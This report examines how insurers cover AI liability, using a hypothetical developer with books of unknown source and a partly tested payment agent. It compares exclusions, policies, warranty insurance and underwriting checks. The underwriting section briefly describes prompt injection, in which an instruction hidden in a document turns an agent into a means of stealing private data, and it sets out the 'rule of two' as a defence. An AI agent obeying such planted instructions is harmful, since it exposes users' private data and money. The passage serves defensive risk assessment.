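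Still, these are arguments by lawyers for policyholders, and National Law Review notes that the courts have yet to test blanket AI exclusions. Larkfield would be better off refusing the exclusion than accepting it and hoping to win in court. If the insurer insists on an exclusion, Larkfield can ask for a *carve-back*, an exception that restores cover for specified claims, such as those over the agent's payments.

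### How far the exclusions have spread

Bloomberg Law refers to 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies by mid-2026. The figure comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, but Rosanes describes it as the number already in force among 4,078 state-level records that Trades Coverage found up to July 31. The records came from 49 states and the District of Columbia and covered several kinds of policy, including E&O and umbrella policies, which provide extra limits above other cover.

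One insurer can have many records, and a record is not a policy. An insurer that filed one form in all 50 places would have 50 records, so 48 such insurers could account for all 2,369 records in force. An insurer can also file an exclusion without using it. The Hindustan Times reports that AIG adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, which gives it the option of using the exclusions later. But the count leaves out most of the *surplus lines* market, where insurers cover unusual risks and generally do not have to file their forms with state regulators. Several of the policies that name AI-caused losses as covered come from that market.

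The trend is still clearly towards exclusion. There were no such records in mid-2025, and Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal (2026), said that insurers were moving very quickly to limit their exposure. Verisk is also considering further optional exclusions, including one for agentic AI, which would apply more directly to products like Larkfield's.

In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads the brokerage business of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI risks would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes such an exclusion. Studer acknowledged that agents and autonomous decisions create "genuinely novel exposures" that brokers, insurers and clients would have to manage together. Marsh is paid to find cover for clients, so its objection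 is unsurprising, but it places enough business to make insurers hesitate. An AI developer may benefit less than Marsh's other clients, because an insurer that agrees to drop an exclusion for a supermarket using a chatbot may keep it for the company that built the chatbot.

### A map of 55 threats and 26 products

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which AI losses insurers cover. It compares 55 threats, such as invented answers and poisoned training data, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently judged each of the 1,430 combinations, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion.

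| Judgement | Combinations | Share of all 1,430 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 17.0% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 8.9% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not relevant, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

Affirmative cover accounts for 53% of the 461 combinations on which the market has taken a visible position. Leung and colleagues call this result an upper bound, and it doesn't measure the chance that an insurer would pay a claim. They used product pages, press releases, regulatory filings and trade reports, and did not examine signed policies. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the policy's exclusions might remove much of that cover. They also counted only three threats as excluded by the ISO forms, although a court that read "arising out of" broadly could find many more.

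Nine products in the study affirmatively cover intellectual-property infringement, which is tied for the most widely covered threat. No product affirmatively covers a lack of provenance. These findings are compatible because an author would sue Larkfield for infringement, not for lacking records of where its books came from. But the infringement category includes both what a model produces and what its developer copied to train it, so Larkfield cannot tell from the study whether any of the nine would pay for claims over its 20,000 works.

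Leung and colleagues later compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents. Seven products cover *model drift*, in which a model gets worse as the world changes, but the incident records contained no cases of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, yet only three products cover it. Insurers may have chosen to cover risks they can measure rather than those that occur most often. However, an incident database is likely to miss model drift, because a gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

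### Policies that name AI

The table compares the main products a developer might consider. It relies mostly on Leung and colleagues, who checked public sources in May 2026. Munich Re's limit comes from the Hindustan Times, the description of Testudo from Ross (2026), and the description of AXA XL from Life Insurance International. The last column is inferred from these descriptions, and the policy wording may differ.

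| Product | Likely buyer | Losses described | Reported limit | Covers the developer's own training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A company that guarantees its AI's performance | Underperformance, including drift | $50m | Unlikely |
| Armilla AI Liability | A company whose E&O policy covers its AI poorly | Model errors, agent failures, invented answers | $25m | Unclear |
| AIUC | A company with AI agents | Invented answers, intellectual-property infringement, data leaks | $50m | Unclear |
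| Testudo | A company using generative AI in its business | Harm that its generative AI causes | – | Probably not |
| AXA XL endorsement to a cyber policy | A company building its own generative model | Poisoned training data, negligent use of copyrighted material | – | Yes, at least partly |

Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, backs a performance warranty, so it addresses the agent's accuracy rather than the books. AIUC, the start-up that employs Trout, ties its policy to an audit against its own standard for AI agents. Testudo's chief executive told Ross that it can quote within an hour from high-level facts about the customer's business and its "base model provider". That suits a company that has built a product on somebody else's model. Larkfield trained its own, so Testudo's quick questions seem unlikely to uncover the most important fact about its data.

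AXA XL's endorsement, introduced in October 2024, appears to fit Larkfield's needs best because it is aimed at companies that develop their own generative models. However, the word "negligent" limits its cover. It might cover a claim if Larkfield used the books because nobody checked their source, but probably not if a manager knew that they came from a pirate library.

Newer products mostly serve other buyers. HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. That month, a Lloyd's syndicate managed by Apollo announced a programme with Marsh for Uber's autonomous vehicles. Two Lloyd's specialists, Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC, have extended their intellectual-property defence cover to AI. Larkfield would have to ask whether that cover pays damages and settlements or only legal fees.

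An affirmative policy can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems that the insured cannot explain. Under the first kind, Larkfield could lose its cover if it replaced its model in March and forgot to tell the insurer. The second kind would be nearly worthless to Larkfield, since nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a particular answer.

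Larkfield should therefore ask for the full wording before it compares prices, and give its broker a sentence to put to every insurer:

> The policy covers claims that the insured infringed copyright by obtaining, storing or copying the scheduled works to train the scheduled model or any later version of it. It also covers claims over the model's output.

If an insurer accepts the whole sentence, it has agreed to cover the provenance gap. If it will accept only the final clause, it is offering to cover only the model's outputs, and Larkfield would have to find cover elsewhere for claims over training.

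### When the limits run out

Larkfield can probably get a $25m limit from one insurer. Developers that need more usually build a *tower*, in which a first insurer pays up to its limit and others pay for losses above it. All the policies in a tower need to have the same exclusions. Suppose Larkfield's first insurer provides $10m of cover that includes AI, and a second provides the next $15m but excludes AI. If the agent causes an $18m loss, Larkfield pays its $5m retention, the first insurer pays $10m and the second pays nothing, so Larkfield also has to pay the remaining $3m.

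The largest developers cannot buy as much insurance as they need. Dey's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* summarises an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. One of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses. Even $300m is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in Bartz. Anthropic's registration statement acknowledged that its insurance did not cover that settlement in full, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini*, a Romanian news report.

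In the same registration statement, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the exposure. According to National Law Review, which quotes the passage, the company may also be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all. The warning alone is weak evidence of a shortage, because a company has good legal reasons to list every conceivable danger before it sells shares, but brokers and insurers describe the same shortage. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the industry did not have enough capacity for model providers. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale does not exist.

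Larkfield has the same problem on a smaller scale. At the Bartz settlement rate, its books would cost it $60m, and it would have to pay $35m of that itself.

### Captives and mutuals

A *captive* is an insurer owned by the company it insures. The parent company puts in capital and pays premiums, and the captive pays the claims its policy covers. OpenAI has discussed setting one up, according to Dey.

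A captive sets money aside for a loss but does not reduce the loss to the group that owns it. Suppose Larkfield puts $10m into a captive that pays for losses above $30m. On the $60m claim, Larkfield would pay its $5m retention, the insurer $25m and the captive $10m. Larkfield would have to find the remaining $20m. Because the captive's $10m also came from Larkfield, the group would bear $35m with or without the captive.

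The captive can still be useful because it stops Larkfield from spending the money on something else before a claim arrives, and it may be able to buy reinsurance directly. Fenwick suggests using a captive for *difference-in-conditions* cover, which pays when an ordinary policy would have covered a loss but for an AI exclusion or a low cap. For example, the captive could pay the $3m that the second insurer in Larkfield's tower refused. However, a customer that requires Larkfield to carry insurance may not accept a captive, because the captive's resources depend on Larkfield.

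A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its policyholders, so a mutual of AI developers would spread losses among them. In the United States, they could form a *risk retention group*, a member-owned company that insures its members' liability. Members could insure risks that commercial insurers refuse to cover, and would have good reason to insist on safety standards because each would pay for the others' mistakes.

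A mutual could run short of money because its members may suffer losses together. If ten companies like Larkfield each paid in $6m, their $60m fund could cover one claim of the size Larkfield fears, but not two. Several of them may have trained on the same pirated books, and a rights-holder who won against one would probably sue the rest. A mutual would work better for separate accidents, such as one member's agent paying the wrong supplier, provided the members' agents did not share a faulty model.

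Members would also have to agree on how much each should contribute. A developer with receipts for every book would not want to pay the same rate as one with none, and might refuse to join. To set different rates, members would have to show their data records and test failures to competitors, or to an independent manager they all trusted. Leung and colleagues think member-owned insurers are plausible where members have similar risks. Larkfield might belong in one with other sellers of payment agents, but probably not in one with OpenAI.

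Capital markets might provide more money through a *catastrophe bond*, whose investors lose some or all of their investment if a stated event happens. Nobody has yet agreed on a suitable event for AI. Leung and colleagues note that a provider's outage or the withdrawal of a model may have little to do with insured losses. A bond that paid out when a model went offline for two days would not help Larkfield if its agent stayed online and paid forged invoices.

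### Public backstops

Some in the insurance industry have called for the US government to back private cover for AI liability. Existing American schemes for nuclear power and terrorism offer two quite different models.

The nuclear scheme relies mainly on the industry's own money. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors contribute, up to about $158m for each reactor. Together these sources provide roughly $16bn, and the law caps liability at that total.

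Congress could apply the same idea to AI. Suppose it required five large developers to contribute up to $2bn each after a disaster, in addition to $500m of private cover. If one of them caused a $6bn loss, each of the five would pay $1.1bn. No developer would have to pay its contribution in advance, and all five would have a strong reason to worry about one another's safety. But the US reactor scheme spreads the cost of an accident over more than 90 reactors. Here there would be only five contributors, and if the one that caused the loss went bankrupt, the other four might struggle to cover its share.

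The terrorism scheme gives public money to insurers. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the government pays only if it certifies an attack and total insured losses pass $200m. Each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, within an overall annual cap of $100bn, and can recover some or all of the money through surcharges on policyholders. An insurer with $1bn of relevant premiums and a $700m loss would bear the first $200m and 20% of the remaining $500m, or $300m in total. The government would pay the other $400m.

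A scheme of this kind helps only if insurers have sold cover, so the 2002 Act requires them to offer cover for terrorism. An AI backstop without a similar rule would not help a company whose policy contains Berkley's exclusion.

The main argument for a government backstop is that if an AI system caused tens of billions of dollars of harm, the developer might go bankrupt and leave most victims unpaid. Private insurers cannot promise such a sum because customers could not afford premiums high enough to fund the worst case. The government would probably face pressure to help after a disaster anyway. If it set the terms beforehand, it could charge developers for its promise and require them to meet safety standards. Limiting insurers' worst losses might also persuade them to write more ordinary AI cover.

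Opponents of a government backstop can point first to moral hazard. A developer takes more risks if the public will pay for the worst results, which are the ones it most needs to avoid. Leung and colleagues rate this danger higher for a backstop than for any other arrangement they compare, and think it would need deductibles and rules against free-riding. They also expect little political support until a large AI loss has hit many insurers at once, which has not yet happened. Without such a loss, nobody knows how to define the disaster, what to charge for the backstop, or whether insurers could cope without it. The largest developers can already pay for many losses themselves, so a poorly priced scheme would subsidise some of the richest companies in the world.

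Capping liability, as the nuclear scheme does, would weaken developers' incentives further. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, addressed to a California working group on AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance should complement clear liability, not replace it. A government could follow that principle by lending money to pay victims quickly, then recovering it from the developer without capping what the developer owes.

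The case for a public backstop is much weaker for training-data claims than for an accident that injures thousands of people. Authors whose books a developer copied have a claim against that developer, which chose its data, profited from it, and could have limited the loss by checking its sources. Covering these claims would make taxpayers pay for books the developer should have bought.

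## Insuring contractual and performance warranties

A buyer that pays $400m for Larkfield gets the undocumented books and the partly tested agent along with the business. If the books were pirated, the buyer may license replacements and retrain the model before any author sues. Larkfield's liability insurance would not pay for that work, because nobody has made a claim against Larkfield. Representations and warranties insurance (RWI) might, because it covers the buyer's own loss when one of the seller's contractual warranties proves untrue.

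### From the seller's promises to a claim

The purchase agreement determines what RWI can cover. In it, the seller (here, Larkfield's shareholders) gives contractual warranties about the company's accounts, taxes, contracts and intellectual property, and attaches a *disclosure schedule* listing exceptions. If the seller warrants that no customer has complained about the agent except as disclosed, and the schedule lists two complaints, the warranty is true and the buyer cannot claim for those two.

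While the parties negotiate, the buyer's lawyers, accountants and engineers examine the company and report what they find, a process called *due diligence*. The buyer's broker collects quotes. The insurer the buyer chooses then charges a fee to start underwriting, typically $35,000 to $50,000 according to HUB International's *2026 transactional risk briefing for private equity* (2026).

The underwriter reads the reports, then questions the buyer's advisers on an *underwriting call* that usually lasts an hour or two. For Larkfield, the underwriter might ask who examined the training data, which files they opened and what they could not trace. Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025* notes that RWI underwriters are asking for more detail on data sourcing and model governance. After the call, the insurer proposes exclusions. The buyer can argue over the wording or do more diligence to get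 an exclusion removed.

Cover usually begins at *signing*, when the parties commit to the sale. Members of the buyer's deal team sign a *no-claims declaration*, which states that they know of no untrue warranty. The sale takes effect at *closing*, often weeks later, and the team then signs a second declaration. The policy typically does not cover a problem that arises between the two dates if the team also learns of it before closing.

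To claim after closing, the buyer has to show that a warranty was untrue when the seller gave it and that this caused a loss. The insurer Mosaic's template, *Buyer-Side Representations and Warranties Insurance Policy*, gives three years from closing for most warranties and six for taxes and fundamental matters, such as whether the seller owned the shares. The insurer has no duty to defend, so if an author sued Larkfield after the sale, the buyer would have to arrange the defence. Any covered legal costs would use up part of the limit.

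Larkfield's buyer chooses a $40m limit with a $2m retention. The premium is 3% of the limit, or $1.2m, paid once for the whole period. Suppose the buyer discovers after closing that the 20,000 works came from a pirate library, and spends $12m on new licences and retraining. The insurer pays the $10m above the retention if the policy covers the loss, and nothing if the policy excludes it.

The buyer may be unable to recover the loss from the seller. Lockton's *Transaction Liability Market Update 2025* estimates that 65% of the policies the broker placed in 2024 and 2025 were for sales in which the seller did not have to pay for untrue general warranties, except in cases of fraud. In such a sale, the buyer would bear the whole $12m.

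### What sellers promise about AI

General warranties about software and intellectual property may not cover a training corpus clearly, so lawyers have begun to write separate ones for AI. Ip and Smith (2025), in *M&A transactions involving AI companies*, recommend assurances about the quality, accuracy and legality of training data, including its provenance. Torys' *Acquiring AI* (2025), from another Canadian law firm, adds the model's performance and any past harm or complaints. Larkfield's buyer might ask for these:

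| Subject | Contractual warranty | Could the seller safely give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Larkfield has the right to use all the data on which it trained its model | Not for the 20,000 works |
| Data records | Larkfield holds a record of the source and licence of every dataset | No, the seller already knows this is untrue |
| Testing | Larkfield tested each release under its written procedure, and the agent performs as its documentation describes | Only if the documentation does not promise that the agent will catch forged invoices |
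| Legal compliance | Larkfield's development and use of AI comply with the law in force at signing | Uncertain while courts disagree about training |
| Complaints | Nobody has complained that Larkfield's AI caused harm or infringed copyright | Yes, if the seller has checked |

Torys suggests that sellers consider limiting the compliance warranty to existing law. This protects them against new statutes but may not protect them against new judgments. A court that decides in 2029 that training in 2024 infringed copyright is interpreting a law that was already in force. A seller who wants protection from later rulings should say so expressly.

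Adding "to the seller's knowledge" to the data-rights warranty shifts the risk of a gap to the buyer. Without those words, the warranty is untrue if Larkfield had no right to use the books, however honest the seller was. If they are included, the buyer must also show that certain people, usually named in the agreement, knew of the problem. Nobody at Larkfield knows where the books came from, so the warranty could remain true even if every book was pirated. The buyer would then have no claim on the seller or the insurer for its $12m.

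A seller who doesn't investigate also benefits from this wording. Many agreements therefore treat the named people as knowing whatever they would have learned from reasonable enquiries. Some insurers will also agree to ignore the qualification when they assess a claim, while others read it into warranties that lack it. Lockton reports that competition has kept such changes to the seller's warranties rare, but warranties about a corpus with missing records are obvious candidates.

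### Why an unverified gap is hard to fit into RWI

RWI works best when the seller believes a statement and the buyer has checked it. The seller of Larkfield cannot honestly vouch for the 20,000 works, and the buyer cannot check them without records. If the disclosure schedule lists the works as an exception, the data-rights warranty does not apply to them, so there is no breach for the policy to cover.

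Suppose instead that the schedule omits them but the buyer's engineers notice the missing records. RWI policies exclude breaches that the deal team knew about. The team could argue that it knew only that records were missing, which does not prove that Larkfield lacked the right to use the books. A similar distinction helps Larkfield keep its liability cover under the known-loss rule. But an underwriter who hears about the missing records on the call will probably settle the point by excluding the works by name.

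If the buyer left the corpus out of its diligence, the policy might exclude all of Larkfield's training data instead of just 20,000 works, because insurers usually exclude subjects that nobody examined. To have the narrower exclusion removed, the buyer would need evidence that Larkfield obtained the books lawfully, or perhaps a sample of the files that satisfied the underwriter.

The agent's evaluation gap is more likely to be covered, because the buyer can run its own tests before signing. But RWI insures statements about the company as it is, not about how the agent will behave later. If the agent pays a forged invoice in 2028, the buyer has a claim only if the payment helps show that a warranty was already untrue when the seller gave it.

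### Excluding one dataset or all AI

Fasken's *When AI meets RWI in M&A*, an August 2026 bulletin from a Canadian law firm, describes both narrow and broad exclusions. An insurer that understands the problem may exclude only one dataset, one customer's claim or one investigation. If the diligence record is incomplete, the insurer may push to exclude every loss arising from the development, use or performance of the company's AI. Fasken also thinks some insurers may move towards standard "absolute" exclusions, whatever the diligence shows. The bulletin describes what insurers might do and doesn't report how many policies contain these exclusions.

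Lockton says some insurers already take a middle course and may exclude copyright infringement broadly, particularly if the company has its own important model trained on publicly available data. Larkfield may well fit that description.

The table shows what Larkfield's buyer would recover under each exclusion. It takes each loss separately, after the $2m retention.

| Problem found after closing | Loss | Excludes the 20,000 works | Excludes all copyright infringement | Excludes all AI |
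|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 20,000 works were pirated | $12m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Larkfield used a news archive outside the terms of its licence | $8m | $6m | $0 | $0 |
| The accounts hid refunds for the agent's mistakes | $20m | $18m | $18m | Disputed |
| Larkfield underpaid its payroll taxes | $5m | $3m | $3m | $3m |

A broad AI exclusion can leave the buyer with a large loss. If Larkfield hid $2m of refunds a year and the buyer paid ten times annual earnings, the buyer overpaid by $20m. Lockton says insurers pay losses based on such a multiple when the buyer supports them properly. The false accounts are an ordinary ground for an RWI claim, but the refunds arose from the agent's performance, so an insurer with an all-AI exclusion could refuse to pay.

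Larkfield's buyer should therefore accept an exclusion for the listed works if it has to, and resist anything wider. It could propose this wording:

> The insurer is not liable for loss to the extent that it results from Larkfield obtaining, copying or using the works listed in the schedule. This exclusion does not apply to any other work, or to any error in the accounts.

Fasken advises sellers to document the origin of their data, their rights to it, and how they tested their models. It also warns buyers about loose definitions of AI.

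### What the cover costs and how often it pays

Larkfield's terms are realistic for an American sale in 2026, though the premium is at the low end. Marsh's *Transactional risk insurance map* (2026) gives average premium rates for the first quarter of 2026. The Baldwin Group's *Transactional liability industry report* gives a narrower range for a limit of up to 10% of the company's value, the kind of limit Larkfield's buyer has chosen.

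| Term | Recent US range | On the sale of Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, as a share of the limit | 3.0–3.7% (Marsh, US and Canada); 3.25–3.50% (The Baldwin Group) | $1.2m–$1.48m; $1.3m–$1.4m |
| Initial retention, as a share of the company's value | 0.45–0.60% (Lockton) | $1.8m–$2.4m |
| Retention after it drops, typically a year after closing | 0.30–0.40% (Lockton) | $1.2m–$1.6m |

Marsh (2026) reports that average North American rates for the first layer of cover rose 16% in 2025 after falling 14% in 2024, returning almost exactly to their 2023 level. Cover costs far less in Britain, where Marsh's map shows rates of 0.4% to 1.2% of the limit. At those rates, a $40m limit would cost between $160,000 and $480,000, although an insurer would probably charge a company like Larkfield more.

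Claims are fairly common. Of the policies that Lockton placed in 2022, 19% had produced at least one claim, up from 10% of those placed in 2020. Insurers denied only 2% of the claims that Lockton's clients submitted, but only about 36% of resolved claims led to a payment above the retention. The low denial rate is also poor evidence about exclusions, since buyers may never submit claims for losses that the policy plainly excludes.

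The largest payments usually concern financial statements. *Marsh Report Highlights Rising Transactional Risk Claims Activity in 2025* (2026) attributes 52% of all payments in 2025 to inaccurate financial statements. Lockton groups intellectual property and information technology together and gives no separate figure for AI. These records therefore cannot show how often insurers pay for untrue statements about training data.

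Late discovery may make it harder to recover on those claims. Only 9% of the claims notified to Marsh in 2025 came more than three years after the policy began, but copyright owners can take longer to discover what a developer copied. If Larkfield's buyer closed in 2027 and learned about the books in 2031, a three-year warranty would have expired. The buyer could ask for a six-year data-rights warranty, but an insurer might refuse or charge more.

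### Other ways to share the risk in a sale

If the insurer excludes the 20,000 works, the buyer and seller can divide the risk between themselves. Kennedys' *Negotiating transaction documents in 2026* describes sales in which RWI is the buyer's main protection and the seller makes a limited promise to pay for matters the policy excludes.

An *escrow* holds back part of the price. Larkfield's buyer could pay $388m to the seller and $12m to an independent agent, who would hold it for three years. If the buyer has to spend $12m on licences and retraining in that time, it gets the $12m back; otherwise the money goes to the seller. The buyer doesn't have to worry about whether the seller can pay, but it recovers no more than the sum in escrow, and the seller waits for part of its price.

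A *special indemnity* is a promise by the seller to pay for losses from one named problem, whether or not any warranty was untrue. It suits a known gap because the buyer can claim even though it knew about the missing records. However, the buyer may struggle to collect, because Larkfield's shareholders may have spent the sale proceeds or distributed them to dozens of investors by the time it claims. The parties can combine the two arrangements by capping the special indemnity at $60m and holding $12m of that in escrow.

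The buyer and seller can also agree on a lower price. If both put the chance of a $12m cost at 25%, the expected cost is $3m, and the buyer might pay $397m. The buyer keeps the $3m whatever happens, but is $9m short if the cost arises. Since neither side has a reliable estimate of the probability, they may find it easier to agree on an escrow.

| Arrangement | Buyer's recovery on a $12m cost | If the cost never arises |
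|---|---|---|
| RWI that covers the works | $10m | The insurer keeps the $1.2m premium |
| RWI that excludes the works | $0 | The insurer keeps the $1.2m premium |
| $12m escrow | $12m, if the cost arises in time | The seller receives the $12m |
| Special indemnity | Up to $12m, depending on what the seller can pay | The seller pays nothing |
| $3m off the price | The buyer has already saved $3m | The buyer keeps the $3m |

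The buyer could instead make retraining without the books a condition of closing. That would stop further use of the files but would not undo the past copying, so the buyer might still want an indemnity for authors' claims.

### Insurance for one legal issue

*Contingent-risk insurance* covers a single identified legal problem, including one that an RWI policy excludes. For example, DAC Beachcroft's *Transactional liability predictions 2026* describes a well-established market for separate policies on known tax risks that insurers exclude from British warranty policies.

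Lockton reports that insurers have become more cautious about lawsuits already under way. Several lost money, or expected to, on policies that protect a trial award while the losing side appeals, and most have stopped selling them. They are more eager to insure known legal issues that have not yet become disputes. Lockton's examples are a company that fears a patent suit over a new product and one that may not receive a permit. It mentions no policy sold for AI copyright, so this is evidence of a market for similar legal risks but not for AI copyright risk.

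In *When fair use stops at the border*, Armilla questions whether AI copyright risk is insurable at all, since a single model may be lawful in one country and lead to enormous liability in another. Armilla earns money by insuring AI, so it has little reason to exaggerate that difficulty.

An underwriter of contingent risk usually starts from known facts and asks how a court will apply the law to them. If Larkfield had receipts for every book, the remaining question would be whether training on purchased books is fair use. Lawyers could estimate the odds from the judgments, but for the 20,000 works they would also have to guess the facts.

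Lockton adds that insurers of pending or threatened suits look for a severe but unlikely loss, and for more than one way the insured could win. A patent defendant, for example, might argue that its product does not infringe and that the patent is invalid. Larkfield could argue fair use, and that some authors registered their copyrights too late to claim statutory damages. But evidence of piracy would badly weaken the fair use argument, and the late registrations would only reduce the damages.

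### How a performance warranty works

Larkfield's customers may want a performance warranty because they cannot judge the agent before buying it, and an insurer's backing makes the promise more believable.

Suppose Larkfield promises that staff will have to correct no more than 1% of the invoices its agent enters. The *metric* is the share of invoices that need correcting. Most of these errors are small, such as a wrong account code, and cost the customer about $50 each to fix, unlike the costly failures Larkfield looked for in its 3,000 test runs. The *test set* is 5,000 old invoices whose correct entries are known. The agent gets 30 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.6%.

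The insurer and Larkfield then set the *threshold*, the error rate above which the warranty pays. At an error rate of 0.6%, a customer with 20,000 invoices a quarter should see about 120 errors. If the threshold were 0.6%, the warranty would pay in roughly half the quarters through chance alone. A 1% threshold allows 200 errors, which chance alone would almost never produce because the standard deviation is only about 11 errors. A payment would then nearly always mean that the agent or the invoices had changed, or that the test had been misleading.

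According to Emerj, an AI research firm, Munich Re sets its threshold in a similar way. The insurer examines how the developer built and tested the model, estimates how widely the metric could vary, and chooses a threshold that fits the estimate. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the premium depends on the model's quality and the stability of its performance.

Slides published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) distinguish two causes of model drift. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change, for example because customers start photographing invoices on their phones. In *concept drift*, the right answer for the same input changes, for example because a new tax rule requires a different entry for the same invoice. A developer could not predict either change by testing the model on last year's invoices.

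If drift raises the customer's error rate to 2%, the customer has 400 errors in the quarter, 200 more than the warranty allows. Larkfield owes the customer $50 for each excess error, or $10,000, and the insurer reimburses Larkfield. If every customer had the same problem, 250,000 invoices a quarter would produce 2,500 excess errors and a payout of $125,000. Munich Re describes its AI cover as suited to frequent, small losses of this kind.

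### What the performance policies cover

TWAICE, whose software estimates the health of electric-car batteries, was an early customer of Munich Re's aiSure. Carrier Management (2022) reports that Munich Re backed TWAICE's guarantee that its estimates were accurate. The insurer Mosaic now offers up to €15m of similar cover in partnership with aiSure. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, that the threshold depends on the model and on what the provider has promised its customer.

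Armilla's warranty also pays if a product misses the metrics in a contract, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance*. One80, a wholesale broker that sold the warranty, gives more detailed terms in its *Brokers' Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2024), though Armilla may have changed them since. The limit was $1m for each contract and $3m for each model. A customer first had to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem. If the vendor didn't fix it, the customer gave Armilla the data needed to reproduce the errors and access to the version of the model in use. Armilla checked the claim and paid the customer directly.

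The exclusions would leave much of Larkfield's evaluation gap uncovered. According to One80's guide, the warranty excludes adversarial attacks, and inputs that are inaccurate or misleading compared with the data Armilla examined. A forged invoice arguably falls under both exclusions. An insurer can back the 0.6% error rate because Larkfield measured it, but nobody has measured how the agent handles forgeries. The warranty also stops applying if the vendor changes the model in a way that alters its performance.

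Larkfield could narrow that gap by having specialists forge 2,000 invoices and adding them to the test set. An insurer might then agree to a separate threshold for forgeries, although fraudsters would keep inventing new kinds. The warranty would still be a poor substitute for liability cover against large losses. If the agent paid a forged invoice for $100,000, it would count as only one error that quarter, and the warranty would pay at most $50 for it.

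A performance warranty would not cover Larkfield's liability for copying the books, however much the agent was tested. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* argues that underperformance is insurable because it occurs by chance and causes measurable losses. An insurer can count errors every quarter and compare them with the warranty's threshold. But the error count doesn't show whether Larkfield had the right to copy a book, because an agent trained on 20,000 pirated books could still enter every invoice correctly. Munich Re offers separate liability cover for generative AI that names copyright infringement, but Larkfield would have to ask whether it includes copying during training.

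## Checking the evidence before cover is offered

A liability underwriter has to decide whether to cover Larkfield's books and its agent before either has caused a loss, and at first the underwriter has only Larkfield's own statements about them. The underwriter can check those statements in six ways, each usually stronger and more expensive than the one before.

| Check | What it can establish | How an applicant could mislead | When to stop |
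|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What Larkfield will state in writing | Answer "yes" when the truth is "partly" | An answer rules out cover, or the insurer will exclude the risk anyway |
| Documents | What Larkfield recorded at the time | Supply the test policy but not the failed tests | Separate records agree, or Larkfield has clearly lost them |
| Interviews | How staff really work, and what they remember | Send a coached manager instead of the engineer | People interviewed separately give accounts that match the records |
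| Sampling | How common a recognisable problem is | Remove suspicious files first | The range is narrow enough to choose between covering and excluding |
| Independent testing | How one version behaves on chosen inputs | Submit a version that customers don't use | The agent needs repair, or more runs would not change the terms |
| Audit with internal access | Whether Larkfield does what its documents describe | Keep a system or dataset out of the auditor's sight | The remaining doubts concern the law or the future |

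The underwriter should stop checking once no further result could change its decision. If it has already decided to exclude the 20,000 works from cover, it gains nothing by sampling them. If an interview turns up an engineer's message about a pirate library, the underwriter should find out whether the developer used the library before paying anyone to attack the agent.

### Questions, documents and interviews

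Trout and colleagues list questions about whether customers use the agent directly, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how closely people supervise it, and how open-ended its tasks are. The answers can matter more than the choice of model. An agent that trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents inside a law firm may share a model and safeguards, yet expose an insurer to very different losses.

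They consider questions about staff among the most useful. The underwriter should find out who is responsible for AI risk, what that person has the power to do, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. One such safeguard is the *rule of two*, which allows an agent only two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. This stops an attacker who hides an instruction in a document from using the agent both to find private data and to send it out.

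Larkfield's agent has all three. It reads invoices from strangers, sees its customers' supplier records and sends out money. It may still be safe, so the underwriter should ask what safeguards Larkfield uses, such as having a person confirm every change of bank details by phone.

A questionnaire can collect most of these answers, but Trout and colleagues warn that applicants often answer incorrectly, by accident or on purpose, and that an annual form misses changes during the year. Underwriters may also be too trusting. In one survey they cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the comparison is only suggestive.

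A request to "list last year's releases and the test results for each" is much harder to answer wrongly by accident than a yes-or-no question about testing. The application form should also accept "we don't know" as an answer.

Useful documents include test logs, incident logs, access settings and records of how often staff override the agent. In company sales, Fasken expects insurers may be reluctant to cover inaccurate outputs if the company cannot show clear testing procedures. But genuine documents can still mislead, because the applicant chose which ones to supply. The underwriter can look for omissions by comparing them with other records, for example by picking 20 complaints from Larkfield's customer-support system and checking whether each appears in the incident log. If staff approved 10,000 payments last month and rejected none, the agent may be excellent, or the staff may be approving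 payments without reading them. The time they spent on each payment may show which.

Interviews help most where records are missing. The underwriter should speak separately to everyone who built the corpus, including people who have since left the company. A manager can repeat the disclosure statement, but the engineer who ran the downloads may remember which computer they used, and Larkfield can then search it.

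### Sampling the 20,000 works

Larkfield still has the files, so an examiner can look at them. If each file takes half an hour to examine carefully, examining all 20,000 would take 10,000 hours, while examining 500 would take 250.

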